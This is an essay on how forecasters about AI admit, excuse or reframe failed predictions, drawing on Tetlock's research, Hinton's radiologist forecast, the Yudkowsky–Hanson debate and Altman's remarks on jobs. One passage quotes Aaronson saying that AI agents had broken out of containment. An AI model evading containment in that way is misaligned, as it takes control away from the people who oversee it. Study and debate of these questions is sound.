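A claim can also matter less to an author's private view than to their public argument. Deleting the broom story from the 2017 talk removes the difficulty Soares named first. A listener who became worried because of that story has a good reason to worry less, even if Soares never relied on it.

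Another participant suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked. MIRI's writers often meant what humanity would endorse after much more thought, and a model doesn't provide that by answering as an ordinary person would. Barnett replied that the examples set a lower standard, because it doesn't take a moral genius to know that you should not blow up a building with someone's mother in it.

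### How the dispute has gone since

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the 2007 story, objecting that people were misrepresenting it. In a comment that year he gave a reading that is narrow but fits the text. He said the story concerned only how much information has to get into a system's preferences, perhaps tens of thousands of yes-or-no answers, and that nothing in the story ruled out people entering those answers by hand.

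A critic in the same exchange asked what observation would count against the theory. One proposal was a model that roughly matched a top human professional at months-long computer work, carried out instructions as intended, and let people shut it down or alter it. The request seems fair, because if the difficulty begins only above some level of capability, the theory's defenders ought to say roughly where.

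In 2023, Soares told Barnett that he did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to invent the indirect schemes by which some researchers hope to define a good future. He admitted that this prediction tested the point only tangentially. He also recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. That prediction came true, but he made it after GPT-3's release in 2020, and Barnett was asking about a change of view that began in 2007.

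Some people sympathetic to MIRI conceded more than its leading authors did. One writer who mostly agreed with Yudkowsky admitted that, at GPT-4's level of capability, it had been easier than expected to build a system that interprets requests correctly and cares about them as well as GPT-4 does. The writer still thought the problem was unsolved.

Each side conceded something about presentation. Bensinger wrote that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of the caring problem. Looking back after a year, Barnett said that he had been careless with his language and had mistakenly adopted MIRI's framing, but that he had not changed his mind about the substance. Both concessions were peripheral in the strict sense. Bensinger's is more informative because it helps explain why so many readers thought the other problem was central.

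By November 2025 Barnett and two colleagues had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome. The three now made a harsher complaint. They argued that Yudkowsky and Soares treat every new piece of evidence as compatible with what they always believed, either by reinterpreting their old claims or because those claims were vague enough to fit anything. The 2014 agenda is a good answer to the charge of reinterpretation. The charge of vagueness has more force, since a theory that fits both a GPT-4 that grasps human values and one that doesn't gets no support from either.

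Yudkowsky and Soares have since been clearer about which of their claims are central. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *Resources for Chapter 5*, they list two "relatively central points", that almost any problem has a more efficient solution than one involving people and that AI probably won't care about us even slightly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they call caring about us in the right way "a narrow target". Good evidence that advanced systems do care about us would now call for a load-bearing concession, and readers could cite the list to ask for one.

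Barnett's old argument has come back in a bolder form. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey their intentions and preferences to a computer, which they could not do ten years ago, and treats this as a change of paradigm. The premise is close to Barnett's, but the conclusion in the title is much stronger, and Barnett had expressly declined to draw it from GPT-4.

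### Denying that one ever denied it

Some commentators don't concede at all. They deny that AI will do something, and when it does, they say nobody ever doubted it would. Usually they name a new feat that would change their minds. Because they never admit the error, no one asks how much of their argument depended on it.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, called this kind of concession a "neverending shell game" in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He was writing in September 2026, after an OpenAI model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Problems. He wrote out what the player says, with the player's private thoughts in brackets. The player says "no one ever denied that" but admits in brackets to having denied it, then promises to rethink everything next time and adds "no I won't".

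Aaronson attributes those bracketed thoughts to the person he is mocking, but he also counts himself among those who were mistaken. He recalled that twenty years earlier, many computer scientists thought an AI takeover in their lifetimes was fantasy and said they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment or solved Millennium Problems. Both had now happened. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in their lifetimes, and "you and I were *wrong* about it". As a remedy, he suggested imagining how one would have reacted to the news twenty years earlier.

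This works because it applies the standard a person held before they knew the result. But Aaronson names no one who plays the game, and a group of sceptics can look like one person changing position when some of them denied something and others didn't. People can also discover that they chose a bad test. Someone might reasonably decide that solving an equation about fluids is little evidence of whether AI will seize power. They should then say that they proposed the test, that AI passed it, and why they no longer think it's a good one.

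Barnett's charge against MIRI is much like Aaronson's against the sceptics, and a reader can check both by looking for a dated text. The agenda shows that MIRI did not claim that AI would never understand people. Without such a text, the dispute may stay unresolved. Yudkowsky wished that somebody had archived all the old conversations in one place.

### Correction or retraction

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises scientific journal editors on how to decide how much an error matters. Under its *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), editors should not usually retract an article if its main findings are still reliable and a correction could deal with the errors. In the revised *Retraction guidelines* (2025), COPE says retraction is for articles so badly flawed that their "findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon", and that honest error can be the cause.

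The same rule is easy to apply to commentary. If Pell's articles had appeared in a journal, the forecast about translators would need a correction. Garrick's claim that AI systems need a person to check every step would need a retraction, since his main finding was that the risk is negligible. Journals can also publish an expression of concern when a case is unsettled. COPE issued separate guidance on these notices alongside its revised retraction guidelines, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* recommends the new guidance for older articles whose original data may no longer exist. A dispute over what somebody believed in 2007 is more like those cases than like a plain mistake.

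The model fits commentary badly. A journal editor decides between a correction and a retraction, but commentators usually judge their own errors, and the only people who check are opponents with reasons to call every error central. And while a scientific article states its main findings in one place, MIRI spread its conclusion over twenty years of essays, talks and comments, with a different emphasis in each.

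Journals also judge whether the work was sound, so an editor would not retract a careful forecast because events went the other way. Its author may still have to give up the conclusion. Conclusions about AI risk are also often probabilities. If Pell drops from 60 per cent to 42 because engineers have made progress, that is more than a correction but less than a retraction.

Commentators could easily copy the journals' habit of attaching a notice of an error to the original article, so that people who find the old claim also learn of the error. Most commentators announce their errors in a new post or an interview, where readers of the old piece are unlikely to see them. Yudkowsky and Barnett both attached notes to the essays they were arguing over, but each used his note to say that readers had misunderstood him.

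## Blaming timing, bad luck or events nobody could foresee

Anyone can check Garrick's admission that firms adopted AI faster than he forecast. His excuse, that the economics was sound and nobody could have foreseen the fall in prices, is harder to judge, because careless forecasters tend to explain their errors the same way careful ones do.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts and asking those who had been wrong to explain themselves.

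### "I was almost right"

For a study published in 1998, Tetlock collected five-year forecasts from people who studied world politics for a living. The forecasts covered the future of the Soviet Union, white minority rule in South Africa, and whether Canada would stay united. When the five years were up, he went back to the same people.

Many experts whose forecasts failed said they had almost been right. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 nearly succeeded. Some who had expected white rule in South Africa to continue or harden said it would have done so but for two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Anyone who had expected Canada to break up could cite the 1995 referendum, in which Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point. Other experts said they were wrong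 only about timing, or that politics is too unpredictable for a failed forecast to mean much.

Among experts who had been wrong, those who relied heavily on these defences stayed about as confident in their views as before, while those who made little use of them became less confident. The more confident experts had been at the start, the more likely they were to offer a defence.

This doesn't show bias by itself. An expert with a good excuse was right not to change their mind, and Tetlock said that any of the defences could be valid in a particular case. But he also measured how much each expert liked simple, settled answers. The experts rated their agreement with eight statements, such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways", and coders scored a written answer about the violence of the twentieth century for how well it weighed opposing causes. Experts with a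 strong preference for simple answers used the defences more. The Soviet coup came equally close to succeeding whichever expert was describing it, so this preference shouldn't have made much difference to how often they used the defences.

The same paper found that experts did the reverse when they explained the past, and were slow to accept near misses that would have undermined their theories. Some believed that other states always combine against one that grows too strong, which would mean Hitler was bound to lose. They resisted the suggestion that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations. Experts who preferred simple answers were again the most resistant, though they readily accepted near misses that would have saved their forecasts.

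### How far they should have moved

For his 2005 book, Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds after an event with how far they should have under Bayes's theorem. The calculation uses how confident each expert was in their own view over a rival's, and how likely they thought the event would be if each view were true.

Suppose Garrick is 80 per cent sure of his economic theory and gives a rival theory the other 20. He thinks firms have a 90 per cent chance of holding off until 2030 if he is right, and a 30 per cent chance if the rival is. They don't hold off. That outcome had a probability of 10 per cent on his theory and 70 per cent on the rival's, so his confidence should now be:

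(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22, or about 36 per cent

Garrick should become 44 points less sure of his theory. Tetlock's experts lowered their confidence by less than they should have. He used Isaiah Berlin's terms to sort them into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who had been wrong made 59 per cent of the shift that Bayes's theorem required, and hedgehogs made 19 per cent. A typical fox in Garrick's position would end up 54 per cent sure of the theory, and a typical hedgehog 72 per cent. Some hedgehogs became surer of a view after it had failed, as Collins notes in *Expert Political Judgment*.

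When events proved them right, foxes made 60 per cent of the required shift in confidence and hedgehogs made 80 per cent. Foxes adjusted too little whether they were right or wrong, while hedgehogs made most of the required shift when they were right and very little of it when they were wrong. A hedgehog who was right half the time could therefore become steadily more confident.

### Seven defences

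LeCompte lists seven defences from the book. The examples here come from Pell, Garrick and a third invented speaker, Lena Voss. Voss is a chief executive who promised in 2023 that AI agents would be running her customers' accounts departments by the end of 2025.

- The test was unfair, because the conditions for the forecast never held. Voss: "I meant departments that gave the agents full access to their records, and none of them did."
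- Something improbable happened from outside. Garrick blames the fall in prices.
- It nearly happened. Pell: "Two of the biggest translation agencies came within one board vote of replacing everybody."
- It will happen later. Voss: "Make that 2028."
- Nobody can predict such things. Garrick: "Technology makes fools of all forecasters."
- It was the right mistake to make. Pell: "Better to overrate a danger than to miss one."
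- It was bad luck. Voss: "I gave it 80 per cent, and one time in five an 80 per cent chance doesn't come off."

Some of these excuses weaken the speaker's position more than others. If Garrick really believes that nobody can predict technology, he has no grounds for predicting that catastrophe is unlikely. Voss's appeal to bad luck is a good one only if she published the 80 per cent figure in 2023 and didn't come up with it afterwards.

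A claimed near miss is hard to refute because it concerns something that didn't happen. Goldgeier and Tetlock (2001), in *Psychology and International Relations*, observed that experts are especially slow to change their minds when people can argue endlessly about what would otherwise have happened. They also described a "right mistake" from 1989, when many American officials were slow to accept that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were genuine. A defender could say that wrongly trusting him would have done far more harm than wrongly doubting him.

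Tetlock tried giving forecasters partial credit for their near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they matched the foxes only when the credit was implausibly generous. The experts were also unwilling to let their rivals use the same defence.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton helped invent the methods behind modern AI, won a Nobel Prize for that work, and now warns that people may lose control of AI. His best-known failed forecast was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans.

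At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although the podcast Data Skeptic also quotes him as saying that it might be ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet, and said, "People should stop training radiologists now."

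Ten years later, the number of radiologists working in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, according to figures quoted by Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience in 2016. Caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025.

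In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and hadn't made clear that he meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most medical images, as AuntMinnie reported in *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

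He gave up the date and any suggestion that the whole job was about to disappear, but still claimed that AI will take over much of the reading of scans. This partly narrows the original claim, but it is mostly what Tetlock calls the "off on timing" defense.

A mistake about timing matters little to some conclusions. If AI outdoes people at intellectual work in thirty years when Pell said twenty, most of her case for expecting catastrophe survives, though governments have longer to prepare. But in 2016 Hinton concluded that hospitals should stop training radiologists at once, and that advice depended almost entirely on the date. A radiology residency often takes five or six years, so someone who began in 2016 would have qualified by about 2022 and could expect decades of work. Even if AI takes over reading scans in 2045, and Hinton turns out to be right about the direction, the advice will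 have been bad. So his concession about timing was load-bearing for the advice, although he presented it as a small correction. Patients could have suffered badly if hospitals had followed the advice, as The Decoder argues in *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

There is a fair case for Hinton's own account. He literally predicted that deep learning would "do better than radiologists", and the recent success that everyone at the conference had in mind was in classifying images. Gans calls the forecast extraordinarily poor on its face, but he also thinks the real prediction was about diagnosis from images, which he considers within Hinton's expertise, unlike the advice about training. Hinton also allowed that it might take ten years. Some of what kept radiologists busy had little to do with how well software reads a scan. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public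 health insurers, pay for a reading only if a licensed doctor makes the final one.

But Hinton compared radiologists themselves to the coyote, and nobody would close a training programme because one part of a job was going to change. Even the narrower forecast did not come true within five years. In 2025 most radiology software still looked for a single condition in a single kind of image, so a radiologist would have needed to switch between dozens of programs to cover a modest part of a day's work.

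Hinton went further in June 2026, calling his forecast "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* and giving two reasons. He had overlooked that doctors order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper. He had also known too little about the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who disliked company and did nothing but read scans, whereas diagnosis takes up only about a third of a typical radiologist's time. He said he didn't know for sure whether there would be fewer radiologists in future. He still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but gave no date.

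This concession is much better than the one in 2025 because Hinton traced the failure to two mistakes in his own thinking, and anyone can check whether he makes them again. He has at least begun to use what he learned. In the same interview he predicted that AI would replace everyone in call centres, reasoning that people won't make more calls just because calls are cheaper. His interviewer objected that where AI handles the simple calls, human agents now spend longer on the difficult ones. If that continues, Hinton may have repeated his mistake about the job while correcting the one about demand.

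Hinton also said that the 2016 remark was "just a lecture at a hospital" and that he hadn't thought of it as a public statement. Gans remembers him making it on a conference stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, neither of whom pushed back. Perhaps Hinton was thinking of a different talk. But Tetlock's experts often remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they were, so it's worth finding the original words before accepting anyone's account of them.

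This does little to weaken Hinton's warning that people may lose control of AI, which never depended on what happened to radiologists. It is a reason to give his predicted dates less weight, and to be careful when he calls something obvious. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine, and thinks their survival should make us more confident that AI won't displace people in other jobs. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from a profession whose customers' insurers require a human signature.

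### Reasonable, wrong and still at fault

A failed forecast can be reasonable on the available evidence and still contain errors the forecaster could have corrected. In 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the United States invaded in 2003. The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded that the agencies' judgement was wrong but reasonable on the evidence they had. He also found "not only errors but correctable ones". Correcting them would have left the agencies with the same conclusion, but less certain of it.

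In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner say they think this criticism sounds gentle but is devastating (the passage is reproduced in Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*). The agencies had written flatly that Baghdad "has" such weapons. If the agencies had written that it was 60 or 70 per cent likely, some members of Congress might have refused to support a war.

Hinton's "completely obvious" has the same fault. In 2016 a well-informed person could reasonably have thought that software would probably outdo radiologists at reading scans within ten years. But "probably" would not have justified an immediate end to training, because a country that trains too few radiologists needs most of a decade to make up the shortage. Garrick may likewise be right that his economics was sound, but he should still say whether it justified writing that most firms "will" wait until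 2030.

### Three tests of an excuse

An excuse is sound if the forecast would have been about as likely to fail whether or not the forecaster's reasoning was right. Suppose prices collapse, and both Garrick's theory and his rival's imply that firms would almost certainly adopt AI early after a collapse. Early adoption is then no evidence against Garrick's theory, and he can stay 80 per cent sure of it.

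But the collapse, which Garrick calls an accident from outside, may itself be evidence if his rivals had better reason to expect it. If it had a 5 per cent chance under his theory and a 30 per cent chance under the rival theory, his confidence should fall to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06), or 40 per cent. That is nearly as low as the 36 per cent he would have reached with no excuse.

Readers can rarely do this sum, because commentators seldom supply the numbers. But they can check a claim that nobody could have foreseen an event by looking for people who did. Some people saw the problem with Hinton's forecast early. Gans and two co-authors discussed the forecast in their book *Prediction Machines*, and listed five jobs that people would still have to do with medical images, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the software. Gans had found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it.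 He changed his mind after looking into what radiologists do, and Hinton could have done the same. The book didn't foresee the boom, and it left open whether radiologists or other specialists would end up with those jobs.

With enough forecasters, somebody will have predicted almost anything. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, described research with Christina Fang on years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. Forecasters who stayed close to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those whose bold forecasts came true once or twice got a reputation as sages, although they were wrong more often than not. So one person who predicted falling prices wouldn't weaken Garrick's excuse much, but several people who published the right reason for the fall before it happened would.

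It also matters whether the forecaster named the condition beforehand, because doing so makes the forecast less impressive if it comes true. Adding a condition afterwards has no such drawback. Christoph Herpfer, the economist who supplied the figure for working radiologists, also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are probably safe in the medium run as long as AI doesn't make a "quantum leap" to general intelligence. If such a leap puts millions out of work, he can fairly say that he allowed for it. But he hasn't said how to recognise one, so he could also cite the condition after a smaller advance. His condition also excludes the leap that people like Pell expect, so they could accept his forecast without feeling any safer.

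Company leaders' forecasts should be read the same way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He has since said that it may also transform and expand some kinds of work. If most of those jobs still exist after five years, he won't need to blame regulation or a chip shortage, because he said only that AI "could" eliminate them. It would be easier to hold him to the warning if he had given a probability. Hinton allowed himself extra time in 2016, but he attached no condition about demand for scans or who would be allowed to sign them off.

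The hardest test to pass is whether the speaker treats lucky successes the same way as unlucky failures. SoBrief's summary of *Expert Political Judgment* quotes Tetlock's finding that experts blamed bad luck for their failures far more often than they credited good luck for their successes. Suppose Garrick predicted that an AI company would go bankrupt because its prices were too low, and it went bankrupt because its founder stole the money. If he still cites this as proof of his economics, readers have little reason to believe him when he blames bad luck for a failed prediction. They can also ask whether he would accept the same excuse from Pell.

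A single failure can't show whether someone was careless or unlucky. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who expects to win a battle and loses it. Researchers usually address this by scoring many judgements together, such as by checking whether generals who gave themselves a 70 per cent chance won about 70 per cent of the time. Few commentators on AI have made enough dated probability forecasts for this. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected some from 169 experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament included short-term questions partly to find out whether people who do well on them give different answers about human extinction.

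Scoring forecasts together also stops a commentator from explaining away failures one at a time. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a forecast should be wrong one time in ten, and can fairly call that bad luck. If the same person makes ten such forecasts on unrelated matters and their confidence is justified, they would get five or more wrong only about once in 600 sets of ten. Someone who does get five wrong may still have a believable excuse for each, such as a price collapse or a close vote.

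## Admitting to errors that credit the speaker

Pell told a conference that her 60 per cent had been timid and that she should have said 90. Admitting this error made her look better, because her audience heard that she had been right about the danger and had understated it out of politeness. Her admission gives people a new reason to believe her, whereas Garrick's excuse about falling prices only protects the reasoning behind a failed forecast.

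Flattering concessions mostly take two forms. Some speakers say they were too careful because they warned of a harm that hasn't come, and they are glad it hasn't. Others, like Pell, say they didn't take their own thesis far enough. People on any side can do this. Garrick could say he had given the alarmists too much credit, and Voss could promote her own product by saying she had underestimated how good it would become.

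Such an admission may well be true. Suppose one engineer expects a tunnel to take ten years to dig, another expects fifty, and it takes three. The engineer who said ten was wrong by seven years but much closer than the other, and can fairly say that the forecast was in the right direction but didn't go far enough. That comparison is only fair if both engineers were forecasting the same thing, which is less clear in the best-known case from AI.

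### Further to his own side

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would overtake people. Yudkowsky expected a small team to find a few deep insights and write a program clever enough to improve its own code. The program would then far surpass everyone else, perhaps within weeks or hours, which the two men called "foom". Hanson expected AI to improve as most technology does, through many firms' tools and a growing stock of knowledge, so that no single system would get far ahead.

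Nine years later, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman skill at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying human games. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

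He went further in a September 2021 online chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He wrote that, on the spectrum between his position in the debate and Hanson's, "reality has proved way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer". He was unpleasantly surprised by how simple a design could produce systems that work across many tasks, and by how fast they improved with more computing power.

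His next admission was less flattering. He could now imagine AI reaching human level, or somewhat above, without improving its own code, though he had told Hanson that fast progress would come from such self-improvement. He therefore found it more plausible that AI would stay short of superintelligence for a while. "It's not clear that this helps anything," he added. But researchers could use such a period to study systems nearly as capable as the ones they fear, so this part of the admission might be load-bearing, even though the line about the further side of Eliezer is easier to remember.

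Later that year Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned Yudkowsky about the mistake. In the transcript, they disagree about what sort of mistake it was. Yudkowsky said he had concentrated on the most interesting way for AI to speed up and had missed a duller one, running a program on thousands of chips. He thought his argument about self-improvement was still sound, but that it was "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter".

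He also said his "ur-failure", the error underlying the others, was "letting myself be influenced by the whole audience that was nodding along" to Hanson. He had thought about how to persuade those people when he should have asked how reality might differ from his beliefs in either direction.

This diagnosis credits him, since it implies that his fault was to have listened too much to his critics. Anyone who responded by listening less to sceptical audiences would drift further into their own view. The advice to consider departures in either direction is much better and doesn't favour anyone.

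Ngo objected that the old argument had relied on an unstated premise that nothing else would come along and make self-improvement matter less. He said that once this premise was included, the argument was simply incorrect. Yudkowsky replied "Sure", and said the lesson was to state such premises aloud. He had already volunteered that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in similar ways. Neither remark flatters him, and both are more useful to a reader than the one about the ur-failure.

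Ngo then used the concession to challenge Yudkowsky's present case for extinction. He argued that this case also relies on a powerful abstraction, about systems that choose actions for their consequences, and on the premise that nothing will make that abstraction less relevant. A surprise had already defeated a similar premise, he said, so people should trust this one less. Yudkowsky agreed that another surprise might come, but thought that counting on a helpful one was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched. He also said that Ngo had mistaken the point Yudkowsky had argued about longest for the one his case depended on. Yudkowsky still believed that a sufficiently clever AI would improve itself explosively if people lost control of it.

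Yudkowsky is right that surprises need not be pleasant. But in the same conversation he put the chance of an unforeseen development saving humanity below 10 per cent. More uncertainty can hardly make someone that sure of disaster more pessimistic, and it ought to make them somewhat less so.

### Was it the same axis?

Some people who have revisited the debate reject the idea of a single line with Hanson at one end and Yudkowsky further along. They think deep learning, the method behind today's AI, lay mostly off that line and contradicted both men in different ways. The debate covered several questions, and the answers don't all favor the same man.

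| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How simple can a general system be? | Fairly simple, given a few insights | A mass of tools and details | Simpler than Yudkowsky expected |
| How much computing power does it need? | Little, perhaps one desktop computer | A great deal | An enormous amount |
| How much human knowledge does it need? | It could rediscover most of it | A vast stock | None for Go, a vast stock for language models |
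| Will typing facts in by hand work? | No | It looked promising | No |

Yudkowsky was the better guide on the first and last of these questions, and Hanson on computing power. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, wrote that Hanson's side fitted the past decade of progress somewhat better. He pointed out that huge amounts of computing power and data had been central to that progress, and that Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of underrating both. Garfinkel added that Hanson hadn't foreseen deep learning either.

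Hanson also denied that they could learn much from AlphaGo Zero. He had always accepted that simple tools could quickly master narrow tasks, and his claim was about systems with skills as broad as the whole economy's. Language models have since weakened that reply, because they have simple designs and much broader skills than a Go program, but the enormous quantity of human writing they learned from supports it.

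So "further to my side" is a fair description of how simple the designs were and how quickly they improved, but it leaves out computing power, where Yudkowsky was wrong in the other direction. That error matters for policy because governments can find and regulate a data centre full of specialised chips, but would struggle to find a clever program on a desktop computer in a basement. Yudkowsky has since called for international limits on large computing clusters, which would do little against the danger he described in 2008.

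### Confessing to having worried too late

Garfinkel was mainly discussing how much weight people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. Yudkowsky had written at some length about his early mistakes and had disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. But as Garfinkel read them, these accounts of his mistakes were about why it took Yudkowsky so long to become extremely worried about AI. For example, Yudkowsky says that when he first planned to build a superhuman AI, he overlooked how hard it would be to make one safe.

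Garfinkel had other mistakes in mind. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive no later than 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel could find no public sign that Yudkowsky had taken these failures into account.

When someone who now warns of catastrophe admits "I used to be complacent," readers learn that the speaker started where they are and moved after thinking harder. Admitting "I once expected a different technology to kill everyone by 2010" is less flattering, because it shows that the speaker has given this sort of warning before. A speaker who disavows all their earlier views technically covers both errors, but doesn't explain what went wrong, so nobody can check whether it is going wrong again.

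Garfinkel's claim needs a small correction, because Yudkowsky had already admitted a failed forecast in his remarks about the Hanson debate when Garfinkel wrote. Those remarks still fit the pattern, since the failure Yudkowsky emphasised was not being extreme enough. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked, said he hadn't read all of Yudkowsky's work, and put about a 50 per cent chance on finding something he would want to correct. He later published reflections on what he would change.

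Ngo thought the post was much too strong. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said that people who break new ground will always have mixed records, and that most of their rivals look better only because they never made big claims. He would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone's. He also pointed out that many people concerned about AI had moved towards those views over the previous decade, which he thought counted for more than anything in the post.

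Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker does not necessarily have unusually reliable probabilities. His readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5 per cent or 99. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, showed why the number matters to anyone handing out money. If AI is 99.99 per cent likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would do the same makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If the figure is 50 per cent, it makes a difference in one future in two. Shah had the 99.99 figure second-hand, and others guessed that Yudkowsky's considered figure was nearer 95, which would still leave only one future in twenty.

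Other commenters defended Yudkowsky's early errors. One noted that the two clearest examples came from the very beginning of his career, so they are weak evidence about his judgement since. Another gave him credit for acting on his fears, when most people with alarming opinions do nothing about them.

These replies are good reasons to keep reading Yudkowsky, and they explain why a pioneer would make many mistakes. They don't explain why the mistakes he discusses most tend to be flattering. If half of someone's errors were flattering and they picked five to confess without regard to that, all five would be flattering only about once in 32 times. Few commentators' errors split so evenly, so a reader needs an independent list of what went wrong before concluding that someone favored the flattering ones. Garfinkel had at least started such a list.

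### Altman and the jobs that survived

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the other kind of flattering admission on 26 May 2026, when the head of Commonwealth Bank interviewed him for a conference in Sydney. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) has the main quotations. Altman said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology since launching ChatGPT in 2022 and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and said he was "delighted to be wrong about this."

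This is a real concession. He named the forecast and said that his intuitions had been "just off". He also changed a conclusion, since he no longer expects the "jobs apocalypse" that he accused some other AI companies of talking up. His reason was that, after letting an AI answer his emails and workplace messages, he went back to answering some of them himself because he found that people care about dealing with a person. But one executive's experience with his messages is weak evidence about the labour market, and he cited no employment figures.

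Altman kept much of his earlier view. He said the job losses he had feared could still happen. According to Commonwealth Bank's own account, *'We try to think out loud'* (2026), he called today's models "incredibly smart", said the economy was "still very early" in adopting them, and warned against the comforting idea that big changes are far off. Five months later, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026), he was again saying that AI would upend jobs, this time advising young people to start businesses.

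The claim that OpenAI was right about the technology deserves more attention than Altman's delight. Jobs may have survived because customers and colleagues prefer people, or because firms have been slow to adopt AI. Altman mentioned both, and neither makes his product less impressive. Jobs may also have survived because AI is too expensive or unreliable to replace many workers, which would also count against his forecasts about the technology. Barrientos reports in *Sam Altman Walks Back AI Jobs Apocalypse Warning Ahead of IPO Season* that Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for Anthropic's Claude in four months and that its executives questioned whether they could justify the cost.

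Altman's two explanations also lead to different predictions. If firms are merely slow, the job losses may still be coming, but if people will always want to deal with people, many of those jobs are safe. He did give listeners one date to hold him to. Asked why AI hadn't yet produced clearer productivity gains, he said it was all still very new, but that he would be more concerned if people were still asking in a year.

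The admission suited OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $1 trillion. The company benefits if investors think its technology is powerful and voters think their jobs are safe. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, whom Barrientos quotes, noted that Americans feel quite negative about AI and said it was unclear whether executives had changed their forecasts or only their public relations.

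A convenient admission can still be accurate. Barrientos cites Yale Budget Lab research that found no meaningful change in unemployment through March 2026 among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. But Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the executives' change of tone, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had removed a net 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, with young and entry-level workers hit hardest. That is far from an apocalypse, but those are the workers Altman said he had been too worried about.

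Altman also defended having given the warning. He said people tell him he could have spared the world "a lot of fear mongering", but he saw a real risk and thought it worth discussing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly said in June, according to Wallstreetcn, that he had warned about jobs so that policymakers could prepare, that he didn't want to be a prophet of doom, and that lasting unemployment was still a risk.

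### What caution excuses

There is a strong argument on their side. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50. If the loss has probability p, doing nothing costs 50 × p on average, while acting always costs 1. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

50 × p > 1, or p > 2 per cent

Now suppose there are a hundred separate dangers of this kind, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening. Taking the precaution every time costs 100, while never taking it costs about 250, because about five of the losses occur. It is therefore right to take all hundred precautions, even though about 95 will turn out to have been unnecessary, and "You warned us and nothing happened" is a poor objection to someone who acted on those odds.

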